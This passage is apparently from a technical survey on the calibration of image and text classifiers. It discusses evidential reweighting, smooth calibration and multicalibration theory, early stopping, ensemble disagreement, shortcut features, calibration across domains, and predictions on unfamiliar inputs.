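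Evidential alignment uses a network's uncertainty to decide how much its mistakes should count. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, first retrain the last layer to output an amount of evidence, e_k, for each of K classes. The probability of class k and the uncertainty are

p_k = (e_k + 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ_k (e_k + 1)

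Evidence of 6 for plane and 2 for bird gives a 70% probability of plane and an uncertainty of 0.2. Evidence of 69 and 29 also gives 70%, but with an uncertainty of 0.02. The layer is then retrained again on held-out data with the same number of examples from each class. Examples that the first version classified correctly get a weight of 1, and those it misclassified get a weight of u.

Ye and colleagues describe this as giving extra weight to mistakes, but u cannot exceed 1, so their formula never gives a mistake more weight than a correct answer. It mainly reduces the weight of confident mistakes. These may be mislabelled pictures, but a model that relies on a strong shortcut also makes confident mistakes on genuine exceptions. Some of the improvement probably comes from the data rather than the formula. On CelebA, balancing the classes helped by itself, and Hill and colleagues note that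 the held-out pictures of Waterbirds are more balanced across groups than the training set.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA, and from 22.0% to 73.6% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays grouped by diagnosis, race and gender. On CheXpert, however, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.9%. These figures do not separate the loss due to balancing the classes from the loss due to giving up informative features. Ye and colleagues call the second stage "evidential calibration", but they use the name for the reweighting. They report accuracy and do not test whether the new probabilities match observed frequencies.

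## When training produces calibrated probabilities

A model that predicts the true frequency for every combination of features has the lowest possible log loss and is calibrated. Real networks rarely predict this accurately. On new pictures from the same source as the training set, some networks are well calibrated, while others assign 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time. Theory and experiments can already explain much of this difference, though further problems arise when conditions change.

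### Adjusting the forecasts afterwards

Suppose a model gives every sky picture a 90% probability of plane, although only 70% show planes. Replacing each 90% with 70% would lower the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21, and requires no access to the pictures. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for adjusting its forecasts based only on their values would lower its expected loss. This holds for any loss whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true frequency, including log loss and squared error. A perfectly calibrated model can still be far from the best one available, like the constant 70% forecast described earlier.

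Some of these rules are too erratic for a network to learn, such as one that changes 70.1% to 20% and 70.2% to 90%. The main theorem therefore considers only smooth adjustments. They add an amount η(f) to a forecast f, and η may not change by more than f does. For squared error, the theorem compares two quantities:

gap = current expected loss − lowest expected loss after a smooth adjustment

smooth calibration error = largest average of (y − f) × η(f), over all smooth η between −1 and 1

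They satisfy

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

A model is nearly calibrated if and only if smooth adjustments can barely lower the loss. In the example, y − f averages −0.2, so the smooth calibration error is 0.2. The gap is 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04, which is 0.2².

The proof is short. Adding η to the forecasts changes the expected squared error by

−2 × average of (y − f)η + average of η²

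The first term can lower the loss by at most twice the smooth calibration error, and the second never lowers it, so the gap is at most twice the smooth calibration error. Now let β be the smooth calibration error and η the adjustment that attains it. Adding β × η lowers the loss by at least 2β² − β² = β², so the gap is at least β². A similar relation holds for log loss when the adjustments act on the logits.

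Smooth calibration error can differ greatly from ECE. Suppose half of the pictures show planes and half show birds, and a model gives each plane a 49.9% probability of being a plane and each bird 50.1%. With a bin boundary at 50%, ECE is about 0.5, because one bin contains only planes and the other only birds. If one bin covers both forecasts, ECE is zero. The smooth calibration error is below 0.001, because moving every forecast by 0.1 percentage points, to 50%, would make the model perfectly calibrated.

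Błasiok and colleagues suggest why a deep network might come close to this condition. A few extra layers could compute any smooth adjustment of the output. If such an adjustment would clearly lower the loss, further training would probably have found it, or the designers would have added a layer. This argument is informal, but they prove a version for training that minimises squared error plus λ times the network's complexity. If an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Logistic regression cannot change the shape of its S-shaped curve, so it could forecast 79% in the earlier example, where the true figure was 50%.

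### Calibration within groups

Calibration on average does not ensure calibration within particular groups, which is what multicalibration requires. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, define it with functions c that take a picture and its forecast and return a number between −1 and 1. A model is multicalibrated to within γ if

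|average of c(x, f) × (y − f)| ≤ γ, for every c in the collection

If c is 1 for the pictures in a group and 0 for all others, the average forecast in that group can differ from the true frequency by at most γ divided by the group's share of the data. With γ = 0.005, the limit is 5 percentage points for a group with 10% of the data, but 50 points for a group with 1%. Because c can also depend on the forecast, a group can be as specific as "pictures with sky and a forecast near 70%".

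The theorem covers every group that a network with k nodes can pick out. If a larger network with n nodes has an expected squared error within ε of the lowest that any network of that size can reach, then it is multicalibrated on these groups to within √(α + ε). This holds for every size n except at most (k + 2)/α sizes. α can be chosen freely, and a smaller value gives a stricter guarantee but allows more exceptions.

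To see why, suppose the forecasts violate this limit for some group. Attaching the small network that detects the group, and using it to shift that group's forecasts, would lower the squared error by more than α + ε. The combined network has only slightly more than n + k nodes. The lowest achievable error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so there are few sizes at which adding so few nodes lowers it by more than α. At every other size, some network with n nodes must have an error more than ε below the original network's, which contradicts the assumption.

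For groups that a 100-node network can detect, γ = 0.005 is possible with α = 0.00002 and ε = 0.000005. With these values, there may be 5.1 million unlucky sizes, so the guarantee is useful only for networks with far more nodes than that. If the loss includes a small penalty on the number of nodes, there are no unlucky sizes.

A network that meets these conditions must therefore predict about 70% on average for unclear objects against blue sky, provided that such pictures are common and a small network can recognise them. A network that predicts 99% for them could still lower its loss. The guarantee is much weaker for minority groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so even γ = 0.005 would allow an error of 43 percentage points on them.

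Błasiok and colleagues caution that the result does not mean training automatically makes a network fair. They prove properties of the best network of a given size, but they do not prove that gradient descent finds that network or establish how many examples it would need.

### When confidence outgrows accuracy

These theorems concern the expected loss on new pictures, but training lowers the loss on the training pictures. When a network can fit every training label, its weights keep growing, so lowering the training loss no longer reliably lowers the expected loss.

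The table shows the effect for an invented network that gets every training picture right and 90% of new pictures right. For simplicity, all its logits have the same size.

| Size of logit | Confidence | Loss on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Loss on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 90% | 0.327 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 90% | 0.418 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 90% | 0.800 |

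The loss on new pictures is lowest at a logit of 2.2, where confidence is 90%. At a logit of 8, dividing every logit by 3.6 would restore calibration. This adjustment is smooth, but it would raise the training loss, so minimizing that loss does not lead to it.

In their paper on proper losses, Błasiok and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of earlier image classifiers to the networks fitting small datasets perfectly. With a massive dataset, lowering the training loss is almost the same as lowering the loss on new data, so they expect recent image classifiers and language models to be better calibrated.

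### Stopping before the fit is perfect

Another remedy is to stop training before the weights grow too large. Two theoretical studies of early stopping measure calibration more strictly than usual, as

calibration error = average of (forecast − true probability given the whole input)²

A constant forecast of 70% fails this test if the pictures contain any further evidence. The calibration error is useful because it is at most half the excess log loss, which is the expected loss minus its lowest possible value. An excess of 0.02 therefore means a calibration error of at most 0.01, or a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points.

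In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in which gradient descent changes only the weights into that layer. The inputs must be bounded, but the labels can be arbitrarily noisy. They prove that, with early stopping, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples, the width of the network and the training time grow together. The width required for an excess loss of ε is on the order of 1/ε⁸ units (100 million at ε = 0.1) if one knows how far to let the weights move, and 1/ε^(40/3) if not.

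Ji and colleagues showed that perfect fitting is harmful when the input is a single number, though they did not prove that networks need early stopping. Suppose a rule fits every training label and, between two neighbouring examples with the same label, always predicts that label. If 30% of the labels in some region are "bird" at random, both neighbours are birds in about 9% of the gaps between examples. The rule then predicts "bird" in at least 9% of that region, although "plane" is the better answer throughout, and more data does not help.

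A later theorem by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, shows that stopping early and training forever can give completely different results. The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve and that a logistic model with unknown true weights generates the labels. The labels are noisy, but a classifier can still fit every training example because each input has at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples.

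If training stops at the right time, the expected log loss approaches its lowest possible value as the number of examples grows, so the forecasts approach the true probabilities. If training continues forever on a given training set, the expected loss on new examples grows without limit, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. The weights keep growing, which pushes nearly every forecast to 0% or 100%, although the true probabilities lie in between. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the loss and error rate on new data were low at a suitable stopping point and rose as the model began to fit every label.

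Shrinking the logits after training would correct the confidence but not the classifications. For some problems of this kind, Wu and colleagues prove that any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate. With early stopping, the number needed grows only polynomially.

The theorem assumes that training stops when the training loss falls to the level that the true weights, or their most important components, would reach. Nobody knows those weights in practice, so the natural substitute is to watch the loss on held-out examples. The calibration guarantee also requires the logistic model to be correct. If it is wrong, early stopping still brings the loss close to the best that logistic regression can achieve, but the probabilities may be wrong, as in the example with overlapping ranges.

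Weight decay has a related effect. Wu and colleagues compare training for t steps of size η with training to the optimum under a penalty of strength 1/(ηt) on the squared weights. The two resulting weight vectors differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. This is a loose match, since multiplying a logit of 2 by 3.4 raises the confidence from 88% to 99.9%.

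Early stopping can conflict with the goal of getting a network to ignore the disputed feature. After one pass through Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' network already did well on average but misclassified nearly all of the worst group. A network stopped this early may give reasonable probabilities overall because it still relies on the background and has not yet memorised the exceptions.

### Networks that fit contradictory labels

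Many image classifiers train until they fit every label, including the wrong ones. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) studied how such networks classify new pictures when the training labels disagree. They divided the CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and objects, then changed each cat's label to "object" with a probability of 30%, which made only 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, until it fitted all 50,000 training labels.

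The network called about 30% of new cats objects and classified the other animals almost normally, even though no label identified which animals were cats. It might have ignored the few labeling errors or spread its own mistakes over all the animals. A classifier that always chose the most likely label would have called every cat an animal.

The network's answers resembled random draws from the training labels. When Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled a varying share of one CIFAR-10 class as another, the share of new pictures that the network mislabelled followed the share relabelled in training. For the ideal classifier, that share would have jumped from 0% to 100% at the halfway point. The pattern also held when every class kept its label half the time and was given two other labels 20% and 30% of the time.

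The result depends on whether the network can recognise cats. Nakkiran and Bansal call a way of sorting inputs into groups, L, a distinguishable feature if the same kind of network could learn it. To test this, one labels the same number of training examples with their groups and trains a fresh network on them. The feature is distinguishable if that network identifies the group of a new input with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Their feature-calibration conjecture is that for every distinguishable feature, a network that fits all its training labels satisfies

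(group, network's answer) ≈ (group, label)

on new inputs, where the probability of any event may differ by at most ε between the two sides. Nobody has to tell the network about the groups.

The pattern did not appear in a fully connected network, which cannot reliably tell cats from dogs. It also did not appear in a ResNet whose training stopped early, because that network had not fitted the wrong labels.

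The pattern also appears without added label noise. AlexNet correctly identifies whether an ImageNet picture shows a dog 98.4% of the time, but it often confuses breeds. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and the network labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, even though it is wrong about whether a dog is a terrier for about 9% of them.

In the sky example, the conjecture predicts that if the network can learn to recognise sky pictures with feathers as a group, it will call nearly all of them birds, as in training. If it cannot learn anything that separates the birds from the planes, it should call about 70% of new sky pictures planes and 30% birds. The disagreement among the labels would then appear in the proportions of its answers, even if each answer were confident. Its accuracy would be 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, whereas always answering "plane" would achieve 70%. If it also assigned 99% probability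 to each answer, it would be overconfident by 41 percentage points. Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only the answers, not the probabilities, so their experiment does not measure this overconfidence. The evidence for it is that logits grow once a network fits every label.

The conjecture may also hold for a network that relies on shortcuts. If a network misclassified every waterbird on land, the probabilities would change by only about 1.2 points, which may be within the allowed ε. Nakkiran and Bansal say they do not know exactly which networks and datasets the conjecture applies to.

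Nakkiran and Bansal prove, under a mild condition, that the nearest-neighbour rule reproduces the label proportions of a group in its training data. This rule gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If 30% of the training cats are labelled "object", about 30% of new cats will have one of these as their nearest neighbour and get the same label. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that networks act locally in a similar way. Taking the most common label among many neighbours doesn't preserve the proportions, because most cats near a new cat are labelled "animal". A majority vote among many networks doesn't preserve them either, for the same reason, and comes closer to the ideal classifier.

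For networks that have not yet fitted every label, Nakkiran and Bansal propose a weaker version, in which the network's answers on new pictures match its answers on the training pictures rather than the labels of those pictures. A WideResNet trained on scrambled CIFAR-10 labels made the same kinds of errors on new and training pictures throughout training, and made more of them on both as it fitted more of the wrong labels. This agrees with the theory of early stopping, since a network that has not yet fitted the noise does not reproduce it.

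### Disagreement between separately trained networks

If a network's answers resemble random draws, a second network's answers should often differ. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same examples with different random seeds. The two networks disagreed on about the same share of new pictures as each got wrong. This match isn't guaranteed, since two networks that are each wrong 10% of the time could disagree on anything from 0% to 20% of the pictures. Nakkiran and Bansal had already observed the match for networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues' version is more practical because it needs no second labelled training set, and measuring disagreement takes only unlabelled pictures.

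The table shows averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last column is the calibration error of all 100 networks combined, summed over the classes, so it can exceed the usual ECE.

| Difference between the networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
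| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the calibration of ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks. Let the ensemble's probability for a class be the share of networks that choose it, and consider the pictures that 70% of the networks call planes and 30% call birds. Two networks picked at random disagree on such a picture with probability

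0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of these pictures do show planes. A random network is wrong about 30% of the planes and 70% of the birds, which also gives

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

The same holds for any other split of the networks, so expected disagreement equals expected error overall. If the ensemble is not perfectly calibrated, the two differ by at most the calibration error in the table. The actual differences were between 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points, well within that limit.

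Averaging the predictions of an ensemble can recover the uncertainty that its individual networks lack. If every network is nearly certain, but 30% of them predict "bird" and the rest predict "plane", the average gives "plane" a probability of about 70%. A majority vote would return only "plane" and lose the 70/30 split.

Jiang and colleagues do not explain why ensembles are calibrated, or why a single pair of networks is enough to estimate the error. An ensemble of two networks is badly calibrated, with calibration errors above 0.42 on the same scale.

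Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption. The 42% disagreement in the example comes from the ensemble's probabilities alone, and it is the expected error rate if those probabilities are right, which is what calibration means. The same reasoning works for any classifier that outputs probabilities, not only for ensembles.

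They also call the method circular. Trusting disagreement as an estimate of error requires knowing that the ensemble is calibrated on the pictures in question. Checking this takes labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading the criticism, though they consider it reasonable to assume calibration on data from the same source.

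Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They started with the test images on which the networks agreed most and gradually added images with more disagreement. Every measure of calibration got worse as they added these, even though all the images came from the standard test set. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest where an error estimate would be most useful. Yet the difference between disagreement and error levelled off, so disagreement continued to track error better than expected from the calibration measures. Disagreement seems to be a sound guide to error on familiar data, but the calibration of ensembles only partly explains why.

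In the same experiment, averaging the networks' full probabilities gave better calibration than counting their answers. Kirsch and Gal suggest that each network's probabilities contain some useful information about uncertainty that its single answer leaves out.

### How well calibrated image classifiers are now

Studies from 2017 onwards found that image classifiers such as ResNets were systematically overconfident, but later work found that vision transformers were better calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) also reports a lower calibration error for a vision transformer than for a ResNet on ImageNet, using a measure that doesn't group predictions into bins.

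More recent networks have been underconfident, whereas the ResNets were overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared a ResNet and two older transformers with three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate, but their confidence was too low for their accuracy. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older vision transformer.

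Temperature scaling, a simple correction, removed most of this error. It divides every logit by the same number, chosen on held-out examples, and dividing by a number below 1 makes the network more confident. It reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt to 1.6 points and that of the older transformer to 2.1. Two other corrections, both more flexible, did better.

The size of the improvement suggests that ConvNeXt was not close to the local optimum that Błasiok and colleagues describe, despite pretraining on a very large dataset. Hekler and colleagues list network design, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but did not test them. Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, could cause underconfidence. It lowers the label for the correct class from 100% to, for example, 90%, and spreads the rest over the other classes. A network that is always right then minimises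 its training loss by giving the correct class a probability of about 90%.

The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on four datasets: breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four. Temperature scaling helped about as much on skin lesions as on ImageNet, but less on the other three datasets. The more flexible corrections were less reliable than temperature scaling. A network's calibration on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on another task, even when the test images come from the same source as the training images for that task.

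## Calibration when a feature changes meaning or the input is unfamiliar

A classifier that is well calibrated on new pictures from its training source can be badly wrong about pictures from elsewhere. Suppose that planes and birds are equally common, a shortcut indicates the right label for 90% of the training pictures, a core feature does so for 75%, and their errors are independent. One model uses only the shortcut, another uses only the core feature, and a third uses both. The probability each model gives a label is that label's true frequency among training pictures with the same detected features. In a new setting, the core feature is still right 75% of the time, but the shortcut is right only 10% of the time.

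| Features used | Training accuracy | Training confidence | Training log loss | New accuracy | New confidence | New log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 10% | 90% | 2.08 |
| Core feature | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 0.28 | 10% | 81% | 1.70 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated in training, so they have the same ECE, but the two that use the shortcut have lower log loss. In the new setting, the shortcut model is still 90% confident but wrong 90% of the time. Adding the core feature barely helps, because the combined model follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree.

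Temperature scaling could not repair the shortcut model, because it can lower a 90% forecast only towards 50%, and the correct forecast is now 10%. Smaller drops in the shortcut's reliability do less harm. The shortcut model has a lower loss than the core model as long as the shortcut is right at least 79% of the time, so discarding the shortcut helps only if its reliability may fall below 79%.

Something similar happens with chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, which is visible on the X-ray. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a convolutional network on data in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. They measured AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. AUROC was 0.995 when every patient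 with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. It was 0.23, far below the chance level of 0.5, when every patient had a drain except those with a collapsed lung.

Kina and Petersen trace this to calibration itself. Training matches the forecasts in each group to that group's rate of disease. If sick and healthy patients are equally common, the forecasts are 75% for patients with a drain and 25% for those without. On test data in which half of each group is sick, the same forecasts are too high for patients with a drain and too low for the rest.

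To correct for this, one can convert both groups to a common rate of 50% by dividing the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplying them by 3 for the others. A forecast of 90% for a patient with a drain and a forecast of 50% for a patient without one then both become 75%. Kina and Petersen fitted a separate adjustment for each group, which had the same effect, and AUROC became 0.73 on both test sets. The network had therefore learned signs of the disease as well as of the drain. The correction loses accuracy where the drain is a reliable sign, and it requires knowing whether each new patient has one. The test sets were small, with 100 images in total for each data source.

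### Calibration error and shortcut use

If a shortcut can make a model both accurate and calibrated, a low ECE might be a sign of shortcut use. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) looked for this pattern by fine-tuning five language models, including BERT and BART, on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that influenced it most, according to integrated gradients, were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. They conclude that the models with lower ECE tended to rely more on shortcuts.

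Their figures are less consistent than this suggests. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, BERT made more shortcut-based predictions than BART (67% against 54%) and had a lower ECE (11 points against 22). When classifying questions by type, BERT again made more shortcut-based predictions (97% against 91%) but had a higher ECE (39 points against 2). Across all five models, more shortcut use went with lower ECE on three tasks and higher ECE on four. On the remaining task, every model had an ECE of 1 point.

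The conclusion is based instead on a ratio, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) divided by the share of shortcut-based predictions. A low ratio can result from heavy shortcut use or from poor accuracy. In irony detection, BERT made the fewest shortcut-based predictions of the five models, but it had the second-lowest ratio because its F1 score was only about 0.39.

The detector may also count legitimate evidence as a shortcut. One of Bihani and Rayz's examples is the word "awesome" in a positive review, and they acknowledge that topic words such as "President" can be genuine cues in news stories. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a stricter test, based on examples whose label contradicts a cue they contain, such as a negative review that calls a film an awesome waste of time. The test flags the cue as a possible shortcut if a model predicts the cue's usual label more often for these examples than for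 examples without the cue.

The study used only five models and an imprecise detector, so it does not establish that better-calibrated models generally rely more on shortcuts. The calculation at the start of this section supports the weaker claim that a model can rely completely on a shortcut and still have a low ECE.

### Requiring calibration in every domain

Evaluators can learn more from ECE if the training data come from several places and they compute it separately for each. Suppose the shortcut is right 95% of the time at one airport and 85% at another. A model that always gives 90% confidence is calibrated overall, but its confidence is 5 points too low at the first airport and 5 points too high at the second. A model that uses the core feature can give 75% confidence at both airports and be calibrated at each.

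Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose requiring calibration in every training domain, so that forecasts of 90% are right 90% of the time in each one. In a simplified version of Colored MNIST with one yes/no core feature and one yes/no shortcut, colour, the only classifiers of the relevant kind that are calibrated in two domains use the core feature alone or always answer 50%. Because constant forecasts pass, the requirement has to be combined with a loss that rewards accuracy. The penalty that *Invariant Risk Minimization* used in practice fails in this example because it also allows a classifier that uses colour and has a lower training loss.

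Shortcuts that can vary in more ways require more domains. Consider a linear classifier whose score follows a bell curve in each class, with mean M for planes, mean −M for birds, and variance V in both. If the classes are equally common, the true logit at score s is

2Ms / V

A classifier can be calibrated in every domain only if M/V is the same in all of them. Suppose the score is the sum of a core feature, with mean 1 and variance 1, and a shortcut that differs between domains:

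| Domain | Mean of shortcut | Variance of shortcut | M | V | M/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A classifier with a logit of 2s is calibrated in both A and B, although it gives the shortcut as much weight as the core feature. In C the shortcut is reversed and the score carries no information, so every forecast should be 50%. Checking calibration in A and B therefore does not rule out reliance on the shortcut, but also checking it in C does.

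Wald and colleagues prove that when there are d shortcut features, a linear classifier calibrated in each of more than 2d domains must give them all zero weight. One shortcut feature needs three domains, and ten need 21. The domains must differ in sufficiently varied ways, but all except unusual combinations do. If the shortcut features have independent noise of equal strength within each domain, d + 2 domains are enough, or 12 for ten features. These results assume unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues treat them as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification. Like the gradient masks described earlier, the approach cannot detect a shortcut that works the same way in every training domain.

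The groups should also be domains, not values of the shortcut. Requiring calibration separately for pictures with and without sky would push a model towards using the sky whenever the object is unclear, since the right forecasts for those pictures are 70% with sky and 30% without. For the same reason, Kina and Petersen's network learned different rates of disease for patients with and without drains.

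Wald and colleagues tested three ways to use the idea. The simplest is to choose the model with the lowest average ECE across the training domains, among those that are accurate enough on them. In 300 models trained on Colored MNIST, this average correlated at −0.92 with accuracy after the colours reversed. The second adjusts a trained model's forecasts to minimise the squared error in the worst domain. The third, called CLOvE, fine-tunes the upper layers with a penalty on the calibration error in each domain.

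The table shows their effect on models with ordinary training, along with a standard adjustment fitted to all domains pooled. The tasks are to identify land use in satellite images, tumours in tissue samples and toxicity in online comments.

| Accuracy | Original model | Pooled adjustment | Worst-domain adjustment | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use, worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
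| Tumours, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Toxic comments, demographic groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

Only part of the improvement comes from calibration across domains. The pooled adjustment, which ignores domains, accounts for half of CLOvE's gain on tumours and most of its gain on toxic comments. With two classes, this adjustment cannot reverse the order of any two scores, so it improves accuracy only by moving the threshold between the classes. The land-use results are better evidence for the method because the pooled adjustment did almost nothing there. The tumour results are also noisy, since the original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs.

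### Choosing examples to label by uncertainty

Misplaced confidence can also affect which data a model learns from. In active learning, people label a few examples at a time and use the model's uncertainty to choose the next ones. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, argue that this method fails when the uncertainty depends on a shortcut. A model that has learned to associate sky with planes may be confident that a flying bird is a plane, so nobody labels that picture, although its label would correct the mistake. In a simulation with one core feature and one shortcut, their classifier was confidently wrong about a large region of inputs and most uncertain about others that it often classified correctly.

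Their mathematics supports only part of this argument. For a bird in the sky, the core feature and the shortcut push the score in opposite directions, so the score is on average closer to the boundary than it is for a plane in the sky. Predictions on exceptions are therefore more uncertain on average, though some are confident and wrong. In their linear model, with one choice of noise level, exceptions that make up 10% of the pool make up about 21% of the most uncertain examples. When they make up 1% of the pool, that share is only about 3%. Selecting by uncertainty finds more exceptions than selecting at random, but it may find too few when they are rare.

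To find more exceptions, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues average the uncertainty over all unlabelled examples from the same source, such as a camera or a region, and request labels from the most uncertain sources. Averaging reduces the influence of individual exceptions that the model is wrongly confident about. They tested this on Colored MNIST with four sources, one of which contained all the exceptions. The table gives the average number of labels needed to reach each level of worst-group accuracy.

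| Selection method | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 427 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | 360 | not reached |
| Most uncertain examples | 350 | 736 | not reached |
| Random | not reached | not reached | not reached |

Selecting the most uncertain examples worked better than random selection, so "fails" is too strong a word for this experiment. But it was much less efficient than selecting by source. The advantage of selecting by source depends on the sources differing in how many exceptions they contain, and it shrank when the researchers mixed ordinary examples and exceptions within each source.

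### Inputs unlike the training data

In all these cases, the model detects a familiar feature whose relation to the label has changed. An input can also be unfamiliar because its features are faint, distorted or absent. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions on such inputs often move towards a constant answer, although researchers have often expected them to be erratic and overconfident.

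This answer is close to the best a model could give without seeing the input. For log loss, the best such answer is each class's share of the training set, such as 70% plane and 30% bird after training on 700 planes and 300 birds.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text, using convolutional networks and a small Transformer. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects, and skin lesions photographed in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the original network's predictions generally were to the constant answer.

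The pattern also held for networks that predict both a number and its uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs, their predicted uncertainty rose towards the high value that is best when the input is unknown. So the effect is not just that networks produce smaller outputs.

The Amazon reviews dataset is weaker evidence than the others because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that a model had misclassified, to make the change more pronounced. Models tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so this selection could itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant answer.

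The proposed mechanism involves the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. In a trained network, the weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of features that are common in the training data. The internal state for an unfamiliar input matches these combinations less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The biases stay the same size, so they come to dominate the output.

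For example, suppose the final logit for plane is the sum of a signal from the picture and a bias of 0.85. A clear plane might produce a signal of 4, for a logit of 4.85 and a probability of 99%. If an unfamiliar style halves the signal at each of three layers, the signal falls to 0.5 and the probability to 79%. With no signal, the probability is 70%.

Measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks support each part of this account. As Kang and colleagues rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the signal in the later layers weakened and overlapped less with the directions the weights respond to most. When they zeroed the internal state near the end of a network but kept the biases, the output was close to the best constant answer.

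They also prove a related result for deep ReLU networks without biases. Training favours weights that respond almost entirely to one direction in each layer, so an input that misses that direction in even one layer produces only a small output. If the last layer does have a bias, its sign and relative size depend on the labels of the training examples with the smallest margins. The bias therefore approximates the best constant answer only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

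Moving towards the constant answer makes a network's predictions less confident, but it does not guarantee calibration. In the example above, 79% would be too high if the network were right about only half of such pictures. Even the constant answer is calibrated only if each class is as common among the unfamiliar inputs as it was in training. Kang and colleagues measured how far predictions were from the constant answer, not whether the probabilities matched the frequencies.

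They did test whether the effect can lead to safer decisions. A model earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 4 for a wrong one, and scored 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The best constant prediction therefore favours abstaining. Networks trained to predict the rewards abstained more often as inputs became less familiar, and earned more reward than ordinary classifiers that always had to choose a class. A fairer comparison would let the classifier abstain whenever its confidence was below 80%, the level at which an answer has an expected reward of zero. Kang and colleagues used such a threshold only for an idealised model that they had calibrated on the unfamiliar data.

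The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits specifically to fool a network, its predictions moved away from the constant answer and the signal inside it grew stronger. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces for a network that estimates age. Blurring the faces moved the estimates closer to the constant answer, but speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

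### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

If this explanation is right, blur removed the evidence that the network used, while the speckles imitated it. The same distinction applies to the sky. If noise covers a whole picture, the network may detect neither sky nor feathers. It is then likely to be less confident, and its predicted probability of a plane can move towards the share of planes in the training set. A sharp photograph of a distant bird at a reserve is also unlike the training data, but the network still detects the sky clearly, so it may predict "plane" as confidently as it did for similar pictures at an airport.

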